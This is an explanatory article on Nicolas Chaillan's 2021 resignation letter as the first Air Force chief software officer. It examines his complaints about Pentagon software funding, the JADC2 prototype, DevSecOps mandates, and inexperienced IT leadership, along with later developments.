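# Nicolas Chaillan's September 2021 resignation letter on Pentagon software and IT

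## Chaillan, his job and the resignation post

On 2 September 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the United States Air Force, announced his resignation in a LinkedIn post titled "It is time to say goodbye". The post was part farewell and part attack on how the Pentagon funds, staffs and runs its software and everyday computing. His overall complaint was that senior leaders said the right things about modern software but did not provide the money, people or authority to support it.

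### Career and appointment

Chaillan started his first company in France at 15 and became a serial technology entrepreneur, according to Nextgov's *The Air Force’s First Software Chief Stepped Down* (2021). After the 2015 Paris terrorist attacks, he wanted to do something more useful than build another mobile app, and within months he became a US citizen and joined the Department of Homeland Security as chief architect and a special adviser on cybersecurity. ExecutiveGov (2021) also lists him as a former federal chief technology officer at Qualys, a security company.

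The Defense Department hired Chaillan in August 2018 as a "highly qualified expert", a category for outside specialists on limited terms. He began as an adviser on cloud security and DevSecOps (a way of building software, explained below) in the office of the undersecretary who oversees Pentagon buying. He took the Air Force post in May 2019. Some reports say he joined the Air Force in 2018, but Defense One's *US Air Force’s First Software Chief Steps Down* (2021) gives both dates, taken from his LinkedIn profile. Throughout, he also co-led a department-wide programme, the DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Initiative. That role helps explain why so much of the anger in an Air Force official's resignation letter is directed at the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff.

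A Grafana Labs speaker biography says Chaillan's job as chief software officer was to move Air Force programmes to new ways of working. He reviewed their software and their plans for moving to the cloud, checked for contracts that would tie the service to one vendor, and authorised commercial products for use. He worked alongside the programme executive officers, who run the Air Force's portfolios of purchases. On that description, he could evaluate and approve a great deal, but other people were in charge of the programmes, and much of his influence depended on their agreeing with him.

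It also depended on support from above. Chaillan took the post under Will Roper, the assistant secretary who ran Air Force acquisition from February 2018. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts both among a handful of technology-minded civilian leaders in the department, along with Lauren Knausenberger, the chief information officer, and Preston Dunlap, the chief architect. Roper left on 20 January 2021, when the administration changed. He argued in FedScoop's *Will Roper to whoever replaces him at Air Force* that the next acquisition chiefs should, at least for a time, have deep technical expertise, because knowing contracting was not enough.

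Chaillan resigned a little over seven months later. In October he told The Washington Times (2021) that things "actually got worse" under the new administration, which he said did not fund much of the work, and that this was when he decided to leave. He blamed the lack of funding, though the timing would also fit a resignation prompted by the loss of his patron.

### The technology he was promoting

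The letter is written for readers who already know terms such as DevSecOps, which is short for development, security and operations. A DevSecOps team releases small changes often and runs security checks on each one. Under the older method, called waterfall, a team settles all its requirements at the start, spends months or years building, and brings in testers and security reviewers near the end. If a flight-scheduling program built this way mishandles time zones, users may have to wait for the next big release to get a correction. A DevSecOps team can write the fix, run automatic tests and security scans on it, and deliver it to users the same day.

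A military system normally cannot go live until an official signs an "authority to operate", which formally accepts its security risks. There is little point in releasing software often if every release needs a new signature, so Chaillan's job included spreading what the Pentagon calls continuous authority to operate. Under this approach, officials approve the team, its tools and its checks, then keep monitoring them. New versions that pass the checks can go out without repeating the paperwork.

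Platform One is an Air Force team and toolset that offers a ready-made, pre-approved DevSecOps environment, meant to spare each programme from assembling its own. A group writing mission-planning software, for example, can bring its code to Platform One and use the testing and scanning tools already there. A related term is "container", which means a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, so that the program behaves the same way on a laptop, a cloud server or an aircraft's computer. Kubernetes is widely used open-source software that manages containers by starting them, restarting the ones that crash and moving them between machines.

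Cloud One is the companion service for computing power. An Air Force office that needs servers for a maintenance database can get commercial cloud capacity through Cloud One instead of negotiating its own contract and security arrangements with a cloud company.

Both are shared services, so they belong to the wider category of enterprise IT, meaning the networks, email, cloud, devices and log-ins that people across an organisation use whatever their jobs. An airman who cannot open email after moving to another base has an enterprise IT problem, whereas a fault in one fighter's radar software is handled by a dedicated programme office.

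Zero trust is a security design in which the system checks every user and device at each request. Older networks concentrate their defences at the edge, and a user who gets past the edge can often move around inside freely. If a supply clerk already logged in to a zero-trust base network tries to open a pilot's medical record, the system checks again who is asking, from which device and with what permission, and refuses. In *Air Force software is so bad* (2021), Roza, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, compares zero trust to the code that Gmail texts to a user at log-in. Such a code is one part of zero trust, which also covers what happens after log-in.

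Identity, credential and access management (ICAM) provides the reliable answers those checks need. When a captain transfers from a logistics office to an intelligence unit, ICAM systems should recognise the captain's card at the new post, grant access to the new unit's files and remove access to the old unit's. If they fail, zero trust either locks out people who need access or lets in people who should have lost it.

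### The post and its date

MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the opening lines of the post, in which Chaillan said goodbye to the Defense Department and the Air Force and called it "an honor" to have served as the first chief software officer in the US government. He listed what he and his team had achieved, then gave his reasons for leaving in bullet points, which contain most of the criticism. Throughout the post he appealed directly to the leadership, several times starting with "please". For instance, he asked his superiors to give Knausenberger more power and to stop putting officers without relevant experience in charge of critical systems.

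Chaillan published his resignation post on a public site, writing for the public as well as his superiors. Trade and defence reporters printed long excerpts within days, and this account of the letter is based on them.

Much of the letter's message was already familiar to people who followed Chaillan. Shortly before he resigned, he complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Leadership Needs to ‘Walk the Walk’ in Baking Security* about the gap between what leaders said and what they did, and he used "walk the walk" again in the letter. He had been milder in an earlier interview with the federal technology outlet FCW, saying that the department had "the right people and the right involvement" and only lacked urgency at times (FCW, *Air Force chief software officer to resign*, 2021), but by September 2021 he no longer thought the right people were in charge.

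Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the post to 2 September, a Thursday, and Defense One and Air Force Times also place it on a Thursday. MeriTalk reported the post on the day it appeared. An Air Force press official told Defense One that Thursday that the service had accepted the resignation that day. Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China* (2021), published on 14 October, gives the date as 7 September, which cannot be right because Roza had quoted the post at length on 3 September.

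The date of his departure is a little less certain. FCW gave 2 October, a month after the announcement, as his planned last day, while The Washington Times wrote that he "left the government in September", which may refer to the announcement. The 2 October date is the better one to use, as long as it is described as planned.

### The achievements he claimed

By Chaillan's own account, he and his team achieved a good deal, chiefly Platform One and its library of containers, the Iron Bank. The Stack (2021) reports that the library held more than 800 "hardened and accredited" containers, meaning that technicians had closed off known weaknesses and the department had approved the results for use. A team that starts from an approved database container does not have to secure a database from scratch, and it runs less risk of downloading one that an attacker has tampered with.

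Chaillan also wrote that his team had put Kubernetes on weapon systems, including jets and spacecraft, and had shown that containers could work even on old hardware. FCW names the F-16 fighter, and Air & Space Forces Magazine names the U-2 spy plane, adding that the work led to software updates being sent to the plane in flight. This is striking because military aircraft software is usually updated slowly and on the ground, but it does not show how many aircraft could be updated in flight by September 2021.

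The claim about artificial intelligence is less precise. Chaillan wrote that the team had brought AI and machine learning to the jets, to "co-pilot the jets alongside our Air Force pilots". At least one such flight is on record. *The Great Experimenter* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) reports that an AI system meant to ease the pilot's workload flew on a U-2 on 16 December 2020. The magazine credits the U-2 Federal Laboratory, which had taken up a challenge from Roper. Chaillan's office may well have contributed, but a flight on one reconnaissance plane is much narrower than his claim about "the jets" in general.

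In the letter, Chaillan claimed the US government's first large-scale zero trust deployment as an achievement of his Pentagon years. A month later he told Nextgov that he had designed the first federal zero trust system "at any kind of scale" at Homeland Security, his previous employer. He may have meant different scales, but at face value the two claims conflict. It is safer to say that he worked on zero trust early at both departments than to say which was first.

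Other claims are hard to test. He called the DevSecOps effort the largest in the world, inside the world's most complex organisation, but gave no measure for either. He told Nextgov that a dozen agencies outside the Defense Department and five foreign countries were adopting Platform One, which would be good evidence of its usefulness, but those figures are also his own. He did receive some outside recognition, including a Fed100 award in 2021 for his work with Platform One, according to FCW. The products existed and people used them, but he is the only source for the claims about size and complexity.

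The list also supports his argument that shared services can succeed in an organisation as big as the Pentagon. TFiR, a technology site, quotes his answer to the objection that they never will: "That is false and we have demonstrated it with Platform One." He implied that if a small team could manage that much, the obstacle lay with the leadership.

### The reasons he gave for going

Some of his reasons were personal. He wanted more time with his children, and Air Force Times reports that he also planned to look into "rejoining boards". He kept talking about his children after he left, telling Nextgov that he had none when he started the job and three when he quit, which "creates a sense of urgency". His daughters were also part of his worry about competition with China, which he raised in the letter and which became much more prominent in October.

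Chaillan also resigned because he feared he was becoming "technology stale", as pushing what he called laggards took up so much of his time that he had "stopped learning and engaging in innovations". By his own count, he had produced more than 189 "world premieres" during his career. His worry is plausible, because a programmer or founder who spends three years in meetings about budgets and permissions loses touch with the tools, and the Pentagon had hired him for knowing them.

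Chaillan also complained that he had 22 years of experience and that the department had left him "underutilized and poorly leveraged". He wrote that he had spent most of his time "trying to convince folks to engage with me" and to consider better solutions, while other teams kept delivering systems that, in his view, did not meet the basic needs of troops. He added that if the Pentagon would not let people from industry do the work, it should stop pretending to want their help.

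Those three years can also be read differently, because persuasion was a large part of the job as his biography describes it, and someone who has to change how other people's programmes work will spend most days talking to them. The Stack quotes Chaillan's admission that he had more often than not failed to get teams to merge their work, and that some of this "without a doubt, is my fault", although he added that he had tried harder than most of those teams combined. Any such post meets some resistance, but he objected to having to overcome it without the backing of the people who had created the post.

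Chaillan probably did not leave for personal reasons alone. He wrote that the lack of response from leaders contributed to his "accelerated exit", which suggests that he left sooner than he had planned. He said "one of the main reasons" was the refusal to fund a prototype of JADC2, the Pentagon's project to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. In October he called that refusal the last straw. He remembered thinking, "I'm just wasting my time."

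## The complaint about money, JADC2 and duplicated work

Chaillan gave the refusal to fund JADC2 work as one of his main reasons for resigning. The amount was $20 million, which is tiny by Pentagon standards, but it may not have been easy for the department to find because the process for getting military money from a plan to an office is slow and has strict rules.

### How a new office gets its money

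The Pentagon builds its budget through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), which evolved from a process Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in 1961. Work on each year's budget begins more than two years before anyone can spend the money. Leaders set strategy and priorities, and the services and agencies then propose which projects to pay for over the next five years. Once senior officials have resolved disagreements over these proposals, budget staff turn the first year of the plan into a detailed request, which the president sends to Congress. Congress provides the money for a fiscal year that starts on 1 October, divided into accounts such as research, procurement and operations.

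Chaillan started in May 2019, when the fiscal 2020 budget request was already before Congress and much of the work on fiscal 2021 had begun. The first budget he could have influenced from the start was for fiscal 2022, and its money would arrive in October 2021 at the earliest.

Until a new office has a budget line, it depends on what others can spare, which Pentagon staff call out-of-hide funding. An office that needs a $2 million security tool might persuade an aircraft programme to pay for it, then lose the money a year later because the aircraft is over budget. A new office also needs billets, which are authorised, funded posts. Without them, it has to borrow people from units that may want them back, or find money for contractors.

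### "No billet and no funding"

Chaillan wrote that his office still had "no billet and no funding, this year and the next", presumably meaning fiscal 2021 and 2022, since he was writing in the last month of fiscal 2021. He also complained that Cloud One, Platform One and zero trust received no direct funding, according to *What does Chief Software Officer Nicholas Chaillan’s exit say about the state*, a post on Eric Lofgren's defence-buying blog, Acquisition Talk. The defence technology outlet C4ISRNET quotes him as saying leaders did not share his view of "the need to fund teams, like Cloud One and Platform One".

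Chaillan complained that his funding was never secure and that he had to spend his time on "continuous and exhausting fights" to get it. He cannot have meant that there was no money at all, because Platform One existed and people were using it. Out-of-hide funding works especially badly for a shared service. If ten programmes would each save money by using Platform One, each still has a reason to let the other nine pay for it.

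The budget calendar partly explains the lack of money. Fiscal 2021 was probably too early for an office created in mid-2019 to get funding. Timing is a weaker excuse for fiscal 2022, when the lack of funding looks more like the result of a decision or a lost argument.

### The JADC2 prototype

Chaillan's main example was JADC2. By his account, the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked him to join its JADC2 team as chief software officer. It wanted him to help deliver a minimum viable product (MVP), the smallest version users could try, within four months. MeriTalk describes the product as a data fabric, a layer of software that lets people find and use data held in many separate systems.

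Chaillan spoke publicly about the request and felt that doing so put his reputation at risk. He drew up a scope of work based on the needs of troops and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations, such as Central Command). He had only just started the work when the Joint Staff told him there was no fiscal 2022 money for it after all and that it would have to wait for fiscal 2023. He wrote that the department "could not even find $20M", which he called "a rounding error".

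The budget figures support Chaillan's complaint about money. In the Department of Defense's *FY2022 OUSDC Budget Rollout briefing* (2021), Anne McAndrew, the acting comptroller, put the department's request at $715 billion. Chaillan's project would have taken about one dollar in every 36,000 of that. McAndrew also announced $15 million to build climate risks into war games and other planning, so the department can budget for small sums when someone proposes them in time.

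In August 2021, about two weeks before Chaillan resigned, the head of the Defense Information Systems Agency, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, was still talking of producing something "in less than six months", according to AFCEA's *DoD to Deliver Initial JADC2 in Coming Months* (2021). He may have meant a different product, since the Pentagon had publicly identified seven minimum viable products that JADC2 needed (Breaking Defense, 2021).

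No official seems to have explained publicly why the $20 million was unavailable. The Air Force and its chief information officer's office declined to comment to C4ISRNET, but it was the Joint Staff that had turned Chaillan down.

### Why a small sum can be hard to move

Timing may explain much of this. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the JADC2 strategy on 13 May 2021, according to Defense One's *Pentagon’s Accelerating ‘Connect-Everything’ Effort Hinges on Uncertain Cloud Program* (2021). McAndrew presented the fiscal 2022 request 15 days later. If the Joint Staff approached Chaillan around then or afterwards, it was too late to get fiscal 2022 money by the normal route, and the next chance was fiscal 2023.

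The alternative was to take the money from something else during the year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains the rules. The Pentagon can "reprogram" small amounts within an account fairly freely, but from fiscal 2020 until fiscal 2024 the limit was $10 million, half of what Chaillan needed. For research and procurement, the limit was $10 million or a fifth of the budget line, whichever was less, so a research project with a $20 million line could gain or lose only $4 million. Anything larger needs approval from the chair and the ranking member of four congressional committees. The comptroller usually sends them requests once a month.

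Shifting money between accounts is harder still. By law, the money must go to a higher-priority item that meets an "unforeseen" military requirement. The Pentagon had been describing JADC2's goals since 2019, so it would have been awkward to argue that the requirement was unforeseen.

Officials also cannot use small transfers of money to begin new projects. The Department of Defense's *FY 2025 Budget Execution Flexibilities Memo* says a reprogramming below the limit must not "initiate a new start". If officials had applied the same rule to Chaillan's prototype, splitting the $20 million into smaller pieces would not have helped.

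Late budgets are a further obstacle, according to the *Final Report* (2024) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, which Congress created to review the system. When Congress is late in passing a budget, it usually keeps the government running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally bans new starts. The commission found that these delays typically disrupt about a quarter of the fiscal year, and sometimes more. In more than 400 interviews, one of the complaints it heard most consistently was that the process lacked agility.

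The commission also defended parts of the system. It said the slow pace gives many people a chance to object and makes leaders consider costs over several years, while the committees' approval stops the Pentagon from quietly spending money on things Congress did not choose. It proposed raising the limits, including the one for research to $25 million. Chaillan's $20 million would have been under that limit, although the ban on new starts could still have blocked it.

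The Joint Staff sets requirements but does not control budgets. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who led its JADC2 effort, acknowledged that the staff lacked the "power of the purse", according to Breaking Defense (2022). The people who asked Chaillan to build the prototype may therefore never have had the money for it.

Even so, the rules made the money hard to find, not impossible. Officials could have asked the four committees, and it is not publicly known whether they did. Congress does not seem to have been hostile, either. Crall and others asked it for money to experiment with JADC2 technology, and Breaking Defense reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included $25 million for this in its fiscal 2022 bill. A committee's authorisation does not provide cash, but it suggests that Congress would have fairly considered a request for $20 million. Chaillan's complaint about priorities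 therefore still holds, though a "rounding error" in a budget is much harder to spend than the phrase implies.

### Lofgren's case against the budget process

Lofgren puts most of the blame on PPBE, which he says moves decisions from the people doing the work to non-experts who are not responsible for the results. He argues that Chaillan survived for a time by "scrounging for reprogrammed dollars" under Will Roper's protection, and became vulnerable when Roper left. He guesses that Chaillan's office could not have had its own billets or money until fiscal 2024, about five years after Chaillan arrived at the Pentagon. That estimate seems too pessimistic, because work on the fiscal 2022 budget began after Chaillan's post was created or at about the same time, but even the faster timetable would have taken up most of his time there.

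Acquisition Talk also links the money problem to Chaillan's complaint about inexperienced programme leaders. Lofgren thinks the department cannot trust managers with flexible budgets unless they are good, and that good managers will not stay if outsiders make their decisions for them. He would first give "portfolio" budgets to leaders in the parts of the Pentagon that already have talent. Each leader would get a single sum for a group of related projects and could move money between them as needs change. If that worked, he would extend it slowly.

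This is a persuasive account of why a capable official might fail, but it is incomplete. The same process funded other JADC2 work, so somebody had to decide not to fund Chaillan's project.

Lofgren disagrees with Chaillan about technology. He describes himself as a non-expert, but doubts that any single architecture (the basic design for how systems fit together) would suit the whole department, and notes that Kubernetes may not always be the best choice. He still wants the Pentagon to fund shared tools permanently and put someone with technical expertise in charge of them.

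### Duplicated work

Chaillan believed the department was wasting the money it did have by building the same things several times. He wrote that it employed 100,000 software developers but had "almost no shared repositories", which are stores of code that other teams can search and reuse. For example, the Army, Navy and Air Force might each pay for a log-in tool, and each then have to fix the same security flaw in its own version.

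He accepted that several options could be worthwhile if they brought "tangible benefits", so his position was less rigid than the one Lofgren questions. He objected to separate systems "just for the sake of egos", and to silos that let senior officials "satisfy their thirst for power". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that at a lunch before he resigned, he also worried that the Space Force would drift away from the Air Force and add another silo.

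Chaillan accepted part of the blame for his mostly unsuccessful attempts to combine teams. But he claimed, as quoted in The Stack, that some mergers were so painful that they were "designed to fail from day 1", and that people then used the failure as an excuse not to try again. His admission makes his account more credible, but it leaves unclear how much teams resisted sharing itself and how much they resisted his approach.

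There is good independent evidence for the duplication itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022) explains that each service traditionally built its own tactical network, and these networks could not connect with each other. JADC2 was supposed to solve this problem.

The most detailed later evidence comes from *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that the services and combatant commands were still pursuing their projects "largely in isolation". The Air Force had its Advanced Battle Management System, the Army had Project Convergence and the Navy had Project Overmatch, while at least eight combatant commands had their own large data-sharing efforts. Officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed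 to the common goal.

GAO's explanation is less personal than Chaillan's. It cites the services' different requirements, contractors' proprietary designs and the services' tendency to protect their own programmes when money is short. These would produce separate systems even without personal ambition, though an ambitious general could exploit them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the services opposed giving a central Pentagon office control over their technology budgets, arguing that it would cause delays, add work and reduce their autonomy.

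The analysts Clark and Patt call the software that connects the services' systems "orphaned", because each service can find an owner for its own part but nobody is responsible for the connections. This fits Chaillan's experience, since his prototype was meant for everyone and no service had a particular reason to pay for it.

### What JADC2 later delivered

The Pentagon announced a first working version of JADC2 on 21 February 2024, nearly two and a half years after Chaillan resigned. By then it had renamed the project CJADC2, adding "Combined" to reflect the role of allies. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon achieves minimum viable version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (2024), Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the minimum viable capability was "real and ready now" but would not say where it was or what it was for. It is therefore impossible to tell how closely it resembled the product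 Chaillan had been planning, or whether his four-month schedule was realistic.

It is unclear how widely the military was using CJADC2. AFCEA's *CJADC2 Deployment Confirmed, Details Classified* treats it as deployed, but Breaking Defense's *First version of all-service battle network is 'real and ready now'* reports that "budget gridlock" was blocking deployment. Radha Iyengar Plumb, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, said soon afterwards that the system worked but did not "neatly fit" a budget category as a weapons programme would, according to AFCEA's *CJADC2 Works But Consistent Funding Needed*. Chaillan had run into much the same problem in 2021.

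The Pentagon has made some progress since. Central Command told GAO that tools from one series of experiments had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. But GAO also found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress, even though it had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025. That was 70 times the sum Chaillan could not get. The department partly accepted GAO's recommendation to create a framework, replying that a review process it was already developing would serve that purpose. In July 2026 GAO still listed that recommendation and its two others as open.

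Much of the new money has gone to the individual services. The Air Force asked for more than $1 billion for its battle management system in fiscal 2026, nearly double its fiscal 2025 request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says*. The Army put the cost of its new command network at about $3.3 billion through fiscal 2026, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had not estimated the network's lifetime cost. These systems may still work well together, and the Army has tested sharing data with other services and allies.

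Pentagon officials told GAO for its 2025 review that they no longer planned a single data repository or integration layer for the whole department. They intended to connect data where it was already stored, which is closer to Lofgren's view that one architecture will not suit everyone. This still requires compatible connections between systems, and many systems in use were not built to a common standard.

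## The complaint about expertise, authority and basic IT

Chaillan believed the Pentagon gave technical projects to people who did not understand them and denied its specialists the authority to step in. He thought this was why everyday computing in the department worked so badly, and that more money alone would not be enough.

### Officers without technical experience

Military officers usually change jobs every few years, and the new job may have little to do with the old one. Slashdot's *US Air Force Chief Software Officer Quits*, which reposts a story from The Register, describes a custom of appointing "mid-ranking generalist officers" to run specialist projects. Chaillan asked the department to stop putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no experience in the field in charge of ICAM, zero trust or cloud projects that one to four million people might depend on. He praised the officers'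 devotion and attitude, so his complaint was about how the military assigns them.

He argued that these officers "do not know what to execute on or what to prioritize", as Air Force Times quotes him, and that this leads to "endless risk reduction efforts and diluted focus". In military buying, risk reduction means the studies, tests and prototypes that a team completes before it commits to a design. Some of this is sensible, but a lieutenant colonel who cannot tell which of two log-in systems will cope with a million users might order another study because it feels safer than making the wrong choice. Everyone keeps using the old system while the study runs, and the officer may have moved on by the time the results arrive.

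"We would not put a pilot in the cockpit without extensive flight training," Chaillan wrote, so why expect someone with no IT experience to succeed? The commander of a flying squadron is a fairer comparison than a pilot, and it still supports his argument. A pilot flies the aircraft personally, whereas a programme manager supervises engineers, handles contracts and defends a budget, and can do all that well without knowing how to set up a server. A squadron commander also spends much of the day managing people, but the Air Force normally gives that job to someone who can fly.

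Later that month, Chaillan made the argument more carefully to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He accepted that a chief information officer is a manager, but said managers must know at least "the technical basics", or they cannot question their staff properly or notice when someone is misleading them. If they delegate technical questions, he said, "contractors get to make the key decisions", and contractors do not always put taxpayers or troops first. For instance, a contractor might recommend a design that only it can maintain, and an officer who did not know the alternatives would probably approve it.

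This argument is more convincing than the cockpit analogy. His reasoning allows for using many contractors, as he did, provided somebody in government can judge their work. Platform One had about 200 staff when he resigned, most of them private contractors, according to FedScoop's *Air Force software chief Nic Chaillan resigns*.

Chaillan also told the magazine that even skilled people "struggle" with Pentagon IT projects because the organisation is so large and complex. An experienced cloud engineer might therefore fail in the same post. Nobody seems to have compared projects led by specialists with projects led by generalists, so it is hard to know how much of the trouble comes from the managers.

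### How Costello and Richardson replied

Two senior officials responded on 21 September 2021, at a press round table during the Air Force Association's annual conference. Darlene Costello was the acting head of Air Force acquisition, Roper's former job, and Lieutenant General Duke Richardson was the service's most senior military acquisition officer.

Costello largely agreed with Chaillan. She said he had "really helped us move forward" and had drawn attention to changes the service needed to improve its software skills. She took all his recommendations seriously and was looking into what she could do about them. FCW's *Air Force secretary mulls space acquisitions nominees* (2021) also quotes her as saying that her office was using his every recommendation "in a constructive manner" and would continue to after he left.

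On technical leadership, she admitted, "We don't have necessarily all the right talents in the right place," but added that the Air Force did not have "an infinite amount of talent, either". Her office was working with personnel staff on the right balance, and with programme teams on how to get the best from the people in charge.

Richardson was less receptive. He called the issue "a matter of degree" and was not sure he agreed that the Air Force was putting people without a technical background in charge. He said the people working on many of these projects were "pretty darn astute". He also said the service would always choose qualified people, and he thought it did "a pretty good job at that". He was not sure that Chaillan had recommended anything the service wasn't already aware of and working on. He said that, for many reasons, government does not always move as fast as people would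 like.

Richardson's answers are hard to reconcile. If the Air Force was already working on all of Chaillan's recommendations, it was presumably working on the one about unqualified leaders, which suggests there was a problem. Richardson may have meant something different by "qualified", since an officer can have all the required training in military buying without ever having run a cloud service. Neither official said how many IT programme leaders had technical experience, which would have helped settle the matter.

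Costello's admission carries more weight because it was against her own office's interest. Her point about scarcity is also a serious reply to Chaillan. If the Air Force has ten officers who understand cloud computing and thirty posts that need one, twenty posts will go to people who don't understand it. Chaillan would presumably answer that the department should hire or train more specialists, as he had written that IT was a skilled job and that the department should "staff it as such". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the officials were "saying the right things" and that time would tell "if the actions match up".

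The shortage extended beyond the Air Force. In its October 2021 *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. John Sherman*, the Senate Armed Services Committee noted that the Pentagon's previous chief information officer had asked for more posts for engineers and other technical experts but could not get them approved. Sherman, the nominee for the job, replied in writing that the office was properly staffed, but he also named recruiting and keeping IT talent as one of his biggest challenges.

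In July 2026, MeriTalk reported that GAO had found workforce shortages slowing some weapons programmes. In September, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department must use its "fantastically skilled people" in "a much more effective way" (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*). Her remark resembles Chaillan's complaint that the department had underused him, but it does not show whether inexperienced majors still run cloud projects.

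### Who could fix the computers

Chaillan wrote that he and Lauren Knausenberger, the Air Force's chief information officer, were "still largely unempowered to fix basic IT issues", as The Stack quotes him. He said they were "running in circles" over connectivity, cloud and "endpoints" (laptops, phones and other user devices), which any organisation outside the US government would find trivial. "Please empower her," he wrote of Knausenberger.

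They lacked money, among other things, and FCW links the charge to funding as well as bureaucracy. Chaillan also wanted control over people, complaining that "we are not enabled to fix enterprise IT teams within Program Offices", according to TFiR. He could not make a programme office change the team on its log-in project, though he could presumably tell the office that the project was going badly.

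Michael Kanaan, an Air Force officer, gave examples of these problems in an open letter on 25 January 2022 with the refrain "fix our computers". He was director of operations at an artificial intelligence centre that the Air Force runs with MIT. After he logged in, he timed a wait of one hour and 20 minutes for Outlook to open, according to Breaking Defense's *Military CIOs say they take ‘fix our computers’ rant ‘to heart’* (2022). He also described a computer that froze when he opened a spreadsheet and another that had to restart ten times for updates. "Before buying another plane, tank, or ship, fix our computers," he wrote. More than 1,700 people reacted to the letter on LinkedIn.

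The chief information officers of the Defense Department, Army, Navy and Air Force issued a joint reply just over a week later. They acknowledged "a lot of work to do" on user experience, security and office software, but said they "definitely haven't been standing still". Kanaan called the reply "genuine progress".

Knausenberger told Air & Space Forces Magazine that four years earlier the Air Force had rushed to buy many of its laptops to meet a deadline for moving to Windows 10, choosing the cheapest acceptable models. The laptops had old-fashioned spinning hard drives, and two security programs competed for their computing power. The service had since adopted a better standard laptop, and in 2021 she had asked a team to combine the security programs. "There's just not enough money to fix it all at once," she said.

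Knausenberger's account supports Chaillan on the state of the computers but complicates his point about power. She could influence which laptops people bought and assign work to a team, but she could not pay to replace every old machine. She also thought some users put up with problems when they should have called the help desk, and one Air Force employee said he had complained about a slow laptop and received a much faster one. Kanaan's examples may have been unusually bad, and Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he had not seen conditions that extreme. But four chief information officers promised improvements, which suggests the complaints had some basis.

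Sherman told the Senate that the law already let the Pentagon's chief information officer require every service to use a standard set of security tools. But he also said the department spends its budget "in a decentralized fashion", and that coordinating all this activity was still a key challenge. The chief information officer can therefore set a standard but may have to wait for the services to pay for it.

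### The six-month claim

Chaillan wrote that he had told his superiors he "could have fixed Enterprise IT in 6 months if empowered". They never gave him that power, so the claim was never tested. Whether it was plausible depends on what he meant by "fixed". With firm orders from above, six months might have been enough to remove some overlapping security software or replace the managers of a few failing projects.

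Authority alone would not have given millions of people reliable networks, devices and log-ins. New laptops cost money, and a new budget request takes more than two years to provide it. Even moving people between similar services is slow. When the Pentagon cancelled a cloud contract in 2025, officials expected about 1,300 customers to need until the following summer to switch to another contract, although both offered services from the same big cloud companies. Chaillan was probably right that a determined leader could have improved things quickly, but his promise, taken literally, is not credible.

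### The demand for a DevSecOps mandate

Some of the angriest language in the letter concerns DevSecOps. Chaillan wrote that leaders had "repeatedly refused to mandate DevSecOps, not even for new starts in custom software development!" Custom software is written specially for the department, unlike a product such as Microsoft Word. At a minimum, he wanted the mandate to cover new projects, which would not have required the Pentagon to rebuild its existing software.

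Chaillan called the refusal "borderline criminal" because he thought it wasted taxpayers' money, created huge security risks and put lives in danger. Late testing and rare releases leave security holes open for longer. If a war suddenly creates a need for new software, troops may have to fight without it.

Chaillan had made a similar argument at a lunch on 11 August, three weeks before he resigned. He said it would be "almost criminal" for certain programmes to leave security until late, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Leadership Needs to 'Walk the Walk'*. He also said DevSecOps had saved the Air Force's new nuclear missile programme "at least 18 months", and that the teams behind the B-21 bomber and F-35 fighter were using it successfully. These are his own assessments, but they also show that programmes could adopt DevSecOps without a mandate.

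He admitted at the same lunch that a lack of basic IT infrastructure had made DevSecOps difficult to introduce. A team without the right networks and tools cannot comply with an immediate mandate. In the discussion of Kanaan's letter, an instructor at the Air Force Test Pilot School said he had "wasted the last nine months" fighting his base's communications squadron because he wanted to install open-source tools so that his students could work with Platform One.

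The Air Force had relied on encouragement. In *Toyota, DevSecOps, and the Chief Software Officer* (Department of the Air Force, 2019), a memo to all acquisition staff, Roper's office compared DevSecOps to the way Toyota builds cars. Toyota checks quality all along the production line, so workers can fix problems while they are small. The memo offered help to teams that wanted to switch to DevSecOps.

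The Pentagon went further in October 2020, 11 months before Chaillan resigned. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) set out a special route for buying custom software. Teams on this route had to show that their software worked within a year of first committing money to its development, and then deliver new features at least annually. They had to use modern methods and tools, such as DevSecOps. In return, they avoided the Pentagon's standard process for approving military requirements. But existing programmes could choose whether to join, and officials could assign a programme to a different route. Chaillan was right that there was no general mandate, though the department had come closer to one than his complaint suggests.

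He also objected to what he called "water-agile-fall" buying, in which a team works in short cycles but a traditional contract still governs what it does. He preferred "capacity of work" contracts, under which the department would pay for a team's time and decide what the team should build next as users' needs became clearer.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took up much of this argument in a memo of 6 March 2025, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*. He wrote that the Department of Defense was "overdue" in changing how it bought software, and made the 2020 route the "preferred pathway" for all software development in business and weapons programmes. For software bought this way, he told officials to use two flexible buying methods by default. One lets companies propose their own solutions to a problem, and the other allows agreements outside many of the normal contracting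 rules.

The memo does not mention DevSecOps and affects its use only indirectly, by steering programmes towards a route whose rules require modern methods. It also makes that route "preferred" rather than mandatory. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues edict on DOD software acquisition* (2025) reports that, according to a senior defence official, the memo applied to new programmes, and to others when they reached a natural point for changing routes.

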